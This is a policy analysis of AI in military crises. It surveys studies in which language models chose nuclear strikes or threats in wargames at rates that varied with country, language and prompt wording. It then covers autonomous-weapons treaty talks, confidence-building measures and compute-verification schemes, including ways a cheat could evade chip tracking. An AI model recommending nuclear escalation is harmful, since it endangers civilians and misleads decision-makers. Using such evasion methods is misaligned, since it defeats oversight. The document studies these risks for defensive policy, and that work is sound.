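The rate of nuclear options depended more on which country the model advised than on added pressure. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference may reflect countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the models' explanations for China mentioned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Adding pressure, through sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear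 strike, raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

The country a model plays may affect its behavior differently depending on the questions it is asked. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier study led by Jensen in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

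The multiple-choice format also can't capture some of what a model would recommend. In the questions on arms control, the models could only cooperate or refuse, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the refusals may therefore have come from the lack of an option to cooperate conditionally.

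### Reasoning in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language a prompt is written in can matter much more than a few alarming sentences. Nine models each advised Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of what the prompt presented as a game. Launching the weapons would destroy Alpha's opponent, Beta, and guarantee victory, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Alpha was either losing, level or already winning, and each model faced each of these situations 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the launch rates of four of the models, first in English and then in Japanese.

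| Model | Alpha is losing | Alpha is level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

GPT-5.2 and the models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek launched in nearly every case, so using Japanese instead of English made little difference. Most of the models that sometimes held back in English did so more often in Japanese.

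A further test on Claude Sonnet, using the situation where Alpha is already winning, separated the language of the prompt from the language the model had to reason in.

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

Most of the effect came from reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese has many words shaped by the atomic bombings, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on them. Claude's reasoning mentioned the moral cost of a launch more often in Japanese than in English. But Claude Sonnet's launch rate when Alpha was winning also fell to zero in French, and France has no such history. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time in French, compared with 53% of the time in English. So a government that has tested a model in English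 can't assume that the model will behave the same way in the government's own language, or that any difference will make it more restrained.

When the prompt was in English and did not specify a language for the reasoning, Claude Sonnet launched nuclear weapons in 40% of cases. Telling it to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised the rate to 93%. Few people writing instructions for a military system would expect that sentence to affect the decision to launch.

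### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether small changes could make models less aggressive, rather than more, in the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games with each change. One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Each of the others added at most about 50 words to the instructions.

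| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions in the ten unchanged games and none when the model had to consider ways to de-escalate. Giving the model information about escalation helped much less than making it write down its thoughts about it before acting. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can control the models at no cost and without technical training.

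That conclusion goes further than a test of one small model can justify. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained. The instruction to de-escalate depends on users choosing to include it, and a commander who thinks his staff are too timid could just as easily ask for bold options. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game it played against the others. A model that always recommends backing down could encourage the attack its user is trying to prevent.

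Even so, these changes are easy enough for armed forces to try on any model they use. They would have to test the changes in the whole system, with its real instructions and documents, because it is so hard to predict how a sentence will affect a model.

### Playing a leader and advising one

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It was cautious in one, ruthless in another and both in the third.

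| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move of a game it could win safely by launching | 100% of answers |

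Across the studies, models differ from each other and make nuclear threats fairly readily, and the set-up strongly affects whether they go beyond threats. None of these numbers measures the chance that GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

The highest rates came from games in which the model had a reason to try to win. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win. He presented the decision as a game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Software that advises a real government would normally answer an officer's questions rather than play a role. The officer could ask for its reasons, compare its advice with other reports or ignore it. The leader making the decision would also have to live with the consequences, and fear of nuclear war helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev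 in 1962.

But a model can influence a decision without making it. Staff officers usually give a leader a short list of options, and a model that helps write the list can add a nuclear threat to it. Jensen and colleagues worry that models which suggest such threats so readily could make them seem normal. Automation bias would make this worse, especially in a fast-moving crisis. Time pressure may also be why GPT-5.2 became more aggressive.

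None of these studies tested whether a model's advice changes what people do in a simulated crisis. That experiment would reveal more about the danger than another tournament between models. It would need a comparison group without AI, because people in wargames also take risks they might avoid in real life.

The models have also changed. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are long out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all three models that Payne tested, and most of the others in the 2026 studies also have newer versions. A newer model may be more or less restrained. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its appearances in Payne's games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but the tasks were too different to show that Claude became safer. Armed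 forces may also keep using a model long after its developer has replaced it, so old results can still describe software in use.

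## Agreements on human control of weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, and national leaders have made looser promises about AI and nuclear weapons. Armed forces can also agree on rules for avoiding accidents, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972. Each of these approaches could make some kinds of mistake less likely, but none would stop a government that had decided to escalate.

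| Approach | What it asks of states | Main supporters | Main resistance | Escalation it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest | Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and most CCW parties | Russia, the United States, Israel | Accidental, if the main military powers join |
| Political declarations | Test weapons, train users, keep a way to switch systems off | The Netherlands, South Korea, the United States until recently | China, Russia | Accidental, if armed forces comply |
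| Leaders' nuclear pledges | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people | The United States, China, Britain, France | Little in public | Accidental launch by a machine |
| Confidence-building measures | Give warnings, keep a distance, stay in contact | Navies, and states that oppose a treaty | Forces that want to keep their methods secret | Inadvertent and accidental |

### A ban for some weapons and rules for the rest

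Most treaty proposals would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable to use lawfully or that attack people, and would limit what other autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended a similar treaty since 2021.

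Campaigners treat attacks on people separately because people are harder to classify than equipment. Israel's Harpy drone attacks radars that are nearly always military targets, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a fighter who is trying to surrender.

A ban on targeting people would protect civilians, but it would do less to prevent a war between major powers, whose autonomous weapons would mostly attack ships, aircraft and radars. Rules for those weapons, such as limits on how long they may search for a target, matter more for preventing such a war. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and may search for six hours can attack something 600 kilometres away. If it may search for only half an hour, it can reach 50 kilometres, and the area in which it could make a mistake is 144 times smaller.

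### The experts' text of 4 September

The CCW's group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on the elements of a possible agreement. It adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the official clock, which the chair had stopped to finish in time. The actual date was already 5 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held a week later.

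The definition was the hardest part. CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the final text was adopted that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon meets the definition if the people planning the attack give it only a category of targets and it chooses among them, but not if they have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles.

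The next table applies this reading to weapons and software that armed forces already use.

| System | Does it fit the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot selected | No | A person chose the target |
| Harpy | Yes | It attacks any radar of the right kind that it finds |
| Ship's missile defence with an automatic mode | Probably | It can fire by itself, even if the crew usually approves each shot |
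| Maven and Lavender | No | They recommend targets, and people order the attacks |

A treaty with this definition would therefore not cover the software that has sped up targeting the most, and an officer who approves a recommended target after 20 seconds would not violate the treaty.

For the weapons it covers, the text requires control and human judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which could allow a commander to set limits in advance without watching each attack. The text also calls for measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and for users to be able to understand the weapon's likely effects.

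Russia and the United States insisted on weakening several widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final text of the talks no longer includes references to design and development or the request that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These omissions matter for escalation because a government that cannot trace why its drone fired will struggle to convince a rival that the attack was a mistake.

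Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the text created no new legal obligations, and that the word "must" in it only reflects duties a state already has. On that reading, banning weapons that cannot comply with the law adds little, since using them would already be illegal. Austria replied, in effect, that states need a common interpretation of existing law, because otherwise each will decide for itself what the law requires of an autonomous weapon. This is a good argument for a treaty, but it supports a detailed treaty more strongly than it supports the September text.

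### The Russian and American objections

Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". He argued that existing law covers weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

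The American delegate was more positive, praising the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, but said that states needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States proposed several more years of talks, with more sessions each year and technical subgroups. It also suggested that states voluntarily describe how they comply with the law, as a confidence-building measure.

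The United States' broader objection is about sovereignty. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that when the country voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI, it warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters". President Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports.

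Autonomous weapons could plausibly spare civilians in some uses. For example, a drone that can recognise a tank after losing its radio link may hit the tank instead of a nearby house. This is a reason to regulate such drones carefully, but not a reason for states to reject a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

A better objection is that a treaty would be hard to verify, though neither delegation stressed this. The same drone may wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that an army can change in minutes. Inspectors who examined the drone in a warehouse would learn little about how soldiers would use it. Records of each attack could help, but a state at war is unlikely to hand them over. Export controls and inspections work better for large data centres, which are hard to hide.

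Other large states have taken positions in between. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons. In September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. India wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. France was willing to negotiate but would accept whatever mandate could win consensus.

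### How the November mandate shrank

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November with a better chance of starting treaty negotiations than any earlier meeting. By September, 76 states had said they supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. But Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

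In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposed mandate then changed. He supports a treaty. The delegates met in private, so parts of his account rely on what they told others in the corridors.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
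| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States, but most of the objections he describes from the last night came from Russia.

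The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. As Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said, the path to a binding treaty is "still open", but a binding protocol would need another consensus decision, so Russia or the United States could block it in 2028 as well. Panama had suggested in September that if states could not agree to negotiate, the experts should meet for at most five days a year instead of ten.

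Support for negotiations is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations with 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A similar resolution in 2025, which asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation", received 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). States risk little by voting for these resolutions, because they are not binding. At the November conference, where states could have started negotiations, the coalition counted just over 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty.

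### Negotiating without a veto

The CCW's consensus rule did not stop its members from banning lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But armies had little need for those lasers, while drones are now among the most important weapons in Ukraine.

Landmines are a closer precedent. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and more than 160 eventually joined. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

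The ban still changed the behaviour of some states that rejected it. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, and for years its policy made exceptions mainly for Korea, though it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, that ban could break down in the same way, with the states closest to Russia leaving first.

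States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and a few days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Secretary-General António Guterres has also pointed out that the Assembly is the most inclusive forum, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. But several states that want progress dislike this option. South Africa called for treaty negotiations in September but warned that moving them out of the CCW would deepen divisions.

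A treaty that neither the United States nor China had joined would do very little directly to prevent a war between them, but it could influence them through allies and suppliers. If Germany and Japan had banned certain weapons, American forces would find it harder to use those weapons in joint operations, and companies might not want to make parts for them. By contrast, every major power could accept a weak agreement inside the CCW without changing anything.

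### Declarations that fewer states sign

Governments can sign a political declaration within months because it has no legal force. The United States published one on the military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023 and opened a revised version for other states to join that November. It asks states to review whether weapons are legal, test them throughout their lives, train people to recognise automation bias, and ensure that armed forces can switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

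Armed forces that followed this advice would address several of the failures behind the Patriot accidents of 2003. They would still face the risk that a well-tested weapon, working as its commander intended, provokes a rival. The declaration also has no penalties, and without inspections outsiders can't tell whether endorsing it changed anything.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.

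| Summit | States that endorsed its main document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

The later documents were more specific, which may explain some of the decline. But the United States had helped write the principles these summits promoted, and its absence in 2026 fits the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to fall behind Russia and China.

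### What presidents have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Two years earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision.

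The promise made in Lima rules out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system, but it doesn't cover an AI warning system that falsely reports an attack to a president. The American, British and French promise also covers the information given to the president, though having a single officer watch the software might be enough to satisfy it.

Neither China nor the United States is known to have wanted an automatic system, so they gave up little by making the promise. The promise could still be useful if someone later proposes such a system, as two American specialists did in 2019, because a president who built it would be breaking a public commitment. The promise also addresses a danger so great that even a small reduction would be worthwhile.

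Donald Trump and Xi went further on 19 November 2026, if American officials' accounts are right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. But VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned it.

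Nobody outside the two governments knows what the presidents meant by "involved". Taken literally, the understanding would forbid the automatic modes that warships use against missiles, unless switching on the mode counts as involvement, in which case it would forbid almost nothing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. American negotiators in Geneva were opposing binding rules that same week, so the administration probably sees the understanding as a statement of existing practice.

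Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin that day. The three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps to limit or manage nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, and Russia also endorsed it in January 2022, weeks before it invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

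China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their arsenals. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, and this omission may be more significant than the statement. With New START gone, even an exchange of notices about missile tests would be an improvement.

Either side can suspend such talks in protest, so they tend to stop when relations worsen and are least likely to be available in a crisis. The United States ended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China held one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined another because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

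### A channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round under Biden. In September 2026, after another Trump–Xi summit, the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue. The US government also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Such a channel would be most useful if a company's AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders. In the earlier example of an unexplained intrusion during a crisis, Chinese officials had reason to put the chance of a deliberate American attack at 83%. If the American government always denies responsibility when it is innocent and denies it 80% of the time when it is guilty, a denial would lower that estimate only from 83% to 80%.

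Evidence would help far more. Suppose an innocent government could supply convincing records from the company in 90% of cases, while a guilty one could fake them in 5%. Receiving the records would lower the estimated probability of guilt to 22%. So the two governments should agree in peacetime on what records companies must keep and how each government can check the other's.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Chinese officials have long suspected that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China by making the consequences easier to manage. These officials may be more willing to use a channel for AI incidents, because they could need it to explain mistakes by Chinese companies.

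A hotline can prevent inadvertent escalation if both sides want it to work and events move slowly enough for leaders to exchange messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after delays in communication during the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet commanders in the area might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

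### The navies' agreement of 1972

Leaders can't call each other about every encounter between ships, so navies also need rules their officers can follow on the spot. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

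The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires captains to keep clear of the ships they are watching, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks. The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés and meet every year to review them. The agreement limits no weapons and has no inspectors.

American naval officials said that dangerous incidents became much rarer after the agreement. Other things also improved in 1972, including relations between the superpowers, so the agreement may not be the only reason. But in October 1973, when another Arab–Israeli war brought roughly 150 American and Soviet ships close together in the Mediterranean, they avoided any serious collision. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, partly because naval officers ran them with little publicity.

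The agreement could not prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there. The rules worked when both navies wanted to avoid an incident and needed to know what the other would do.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Some of the 1972 rules would need to change because they rely on a captain's judgement.

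| Rule of 1972 | Difficulty with uncrewed craft | Possible new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay far enough away to avoid a collision | Software needs a distance in metres | A fixed minimum distance |
| Don't aim weapons at the other side's ships | An explosive drone is itself the weapon | No fast, direct approach within that distance |
| Signal manoeuvres with flags, lights or radio | A machine may not understand the signal | Standard digital signals that both sides test |
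| Give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises | None | The same notice for tests of drone swarms |
| Review incidents every year | No crew to interview | Exchange of video and software records |

The 1972 negotiators left out a fixed distance because they could not agree on one. A limit would be more valuable now because distance gives people time to decide. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers one kilometre in 20 seconds, which is barely enough time for an officer to approve a defensive shot. If drones had to stay five kilometres away, the officer would have 100 seconds after one crossed the line, and could try to contact its operators before firing.

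The United States and China have a weaker version of these rules. Their 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air is voluntary and was written for craft with crews. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, in view of the ship that was about to recover it. China returned it five days later. Neither government considered the incident worth fighting over, but an armed drone might have treated the approaching boat as an attacker.

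### Markings, no-go areas and shared tests

A government might respond less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crew, but only if the side that fires knows which it is attacking. When Iran shot down the American surveillance drone in 2019, an Iranian commander claimed his forces had spared a crewed aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board. Lights, paint or a radio code could make this distinction easier, and could also show whether a drone is armed or will return fire.

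Marking drones would be useful mainly in peacetime and the early part of a crisis. Once fighting began, both sides would switch off anything that helped the enemy find their drones. A navy could also cheat by marking a crewed ship as uncrewed, though this would endanger its own sailors.

States could instead agree to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as the waters around a disputed island. This rule suits machines better than most rules do, because programmers can build a boundary into a drone's software. But a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour can drift ten kilometres off course if it loses satellite navigation for three minutes. The boundary would have to be at least that far from anything the other side might defend, and both governments would need to agree on what to do with a drone that strayed.

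No-go areas for underwater drones would be most valuable where countries hide their missile submarines. If a government knew that no drones were following its submarines, it would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Soviet officials suggested submarine sanctuaries during the Cold War, but the United States never agreed, because following Soviet submarines was central to its naval plans. China would also find it hard to check that American drones were staying out, since any drone that seriously threatened its submarines would be hard to detect.

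Shared testing standards would help catch faulty weapons before they reached a ship. Governments could tell each other how they test for jamming, false targets and unexpected behaviour without revealing their code. This too has a Cold War precedent. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was developing for its nuclear weapons. He did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans as well.

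Armed forces will not want to reveal the conditions in which their weapons fail, because an enemy could create those conditions. They can share test methods more safely than test results. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in Geneva could include test methods, and India also asked for a forum in which states compare their practices. Türkiye accepted the September text only on the understanding that nobody would have to share source code or training data. A modest exchange of test methods may therefore be the part of the talks that opponents of a treaty are most willing to put into practice.

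## Limits on computing power and how they could be verified

Because software settings on drones are hard to verify, several groups of researchers propose limiting the computing power used to train AI, which inspectors can count. Such a limit could slow the development of the most powerful models but would hardly affect drones.

### Counting battleships

The classic example of a limit on a countable weapon is the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each.

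The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that it needed none because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. Small violations could escape notice but mattered less. In 1936 an Italian cruiser damaged by an explosion had to dock at Gibraltar, where the British found that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit.

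Competition moved to whatever the treaty left out. Navies could build as many cruisers as they liked until the London treaty of 1930 limited those too. Governments also discussed limits on aircraft between the wars but never agreed on any, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

Software is even harder to count than aircraft. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 model take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has them can copy them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that past verification relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check, and that there is nothing comparable for AI systems. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects and TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones. A data centre with 100,000 H100s also draws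 about 100 megawatts, which is hard to conceal.

### When inspection helps an attacker

If spying isn't enough to check an agreement, states need inspections, which can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack.

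In their model, λ is the chance that cheating produces the banned weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the agreement, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of cheating. If states value the future about as much as the present, a state will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

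Suppose S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If cheating has a 20% chance of success, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching it. If faster technology raises the chance of success to 30%, they need about a 90% chance. If a state can't safely allow inspections that catch more than 70% of attempts, an agreement is possible only in the slower case. This matters for AI because a training run can take three months, while a battleship took about three years to build.

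Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To prove it had stopped, Iraq would have had to let them into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Saddam may also have wanted Iran to think he still had them, though Coe and Vaynman doubt this was his motive.

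The Soviet-American treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can help with verification. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them in its own factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower checks. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried three warheads instead of one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz describe.

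AI inspections would need something similar. A complete list of where a country keeps its chips would also be a list of targets for a rival planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Inspectors inside a data centre might also learn training methods that their own country's companies could copy.

### Shavit's plan

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a well-known language model, described the plan that much later work builds on. Every specialised AI chip would run firmware (software built into the hardware) that occasionally saved a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to match each snapshot to a training record. To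 check a match, inspectors and developer would rerun parts of the training together and see whether they got the same weights. Much of this could be done with hashes, short codes calculated from the data, so that the developer did not have to hand over the model.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. If a developer has secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a banned run, and each of those chips holds a snapshot, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But sampling can't find chips that the developer never declared, so Shavit also wanted chip-producing countries to track every new chip from the factory onward.

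Shavit presented this as a set of open problems rather than a finished system. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments can't locate all of them. Researchers have since developed the parts separately.

| Proposal | What a cheat would have to do | Technical state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Divert new chips before anyone registers them, or use old or smuggled ones | Companies keep their own records, but there is no common registry |
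| Location check by signal | Fake an answer from the permitted place | Working prototype, and a company tool in use |
| Training records kept on chips | Alter the firmware, or invent a training history that fits the snapshots | Research |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Disguise the work, or do it elsewhere | Basic inspections are possible now |
| Cap on training compute | Understate a run, or train in an undeclared data centre | Easy to define, but only as reliable as the other checks |

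### Finding out where a chip is

The simplest location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

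Delaying the reply only makes a chip seem further away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that unusually fast private lines could make it seem closer, but even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would raise the limit only to 750 kilometres. A more effective way to cheat would be to take over the server, or to extract the chip's secret key and answer from another computer. The check also fails while a chip is switched off in a warehouse or on its way to a customer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure would buy only about 420 H200s at $30,000 each.

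Inspectors could also visit in person, but they can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector could detect dummy servers by switching one on and checking its chips' identities electronically.

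Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method, which is to ask owners to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing, asking for 60 at random would reveal the problem 95% of the time. This need not disrupt the site much, because a data centre with 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year. The method requires a registry of serial numbers and owners, which the American government doesn't yet have.

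In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing.

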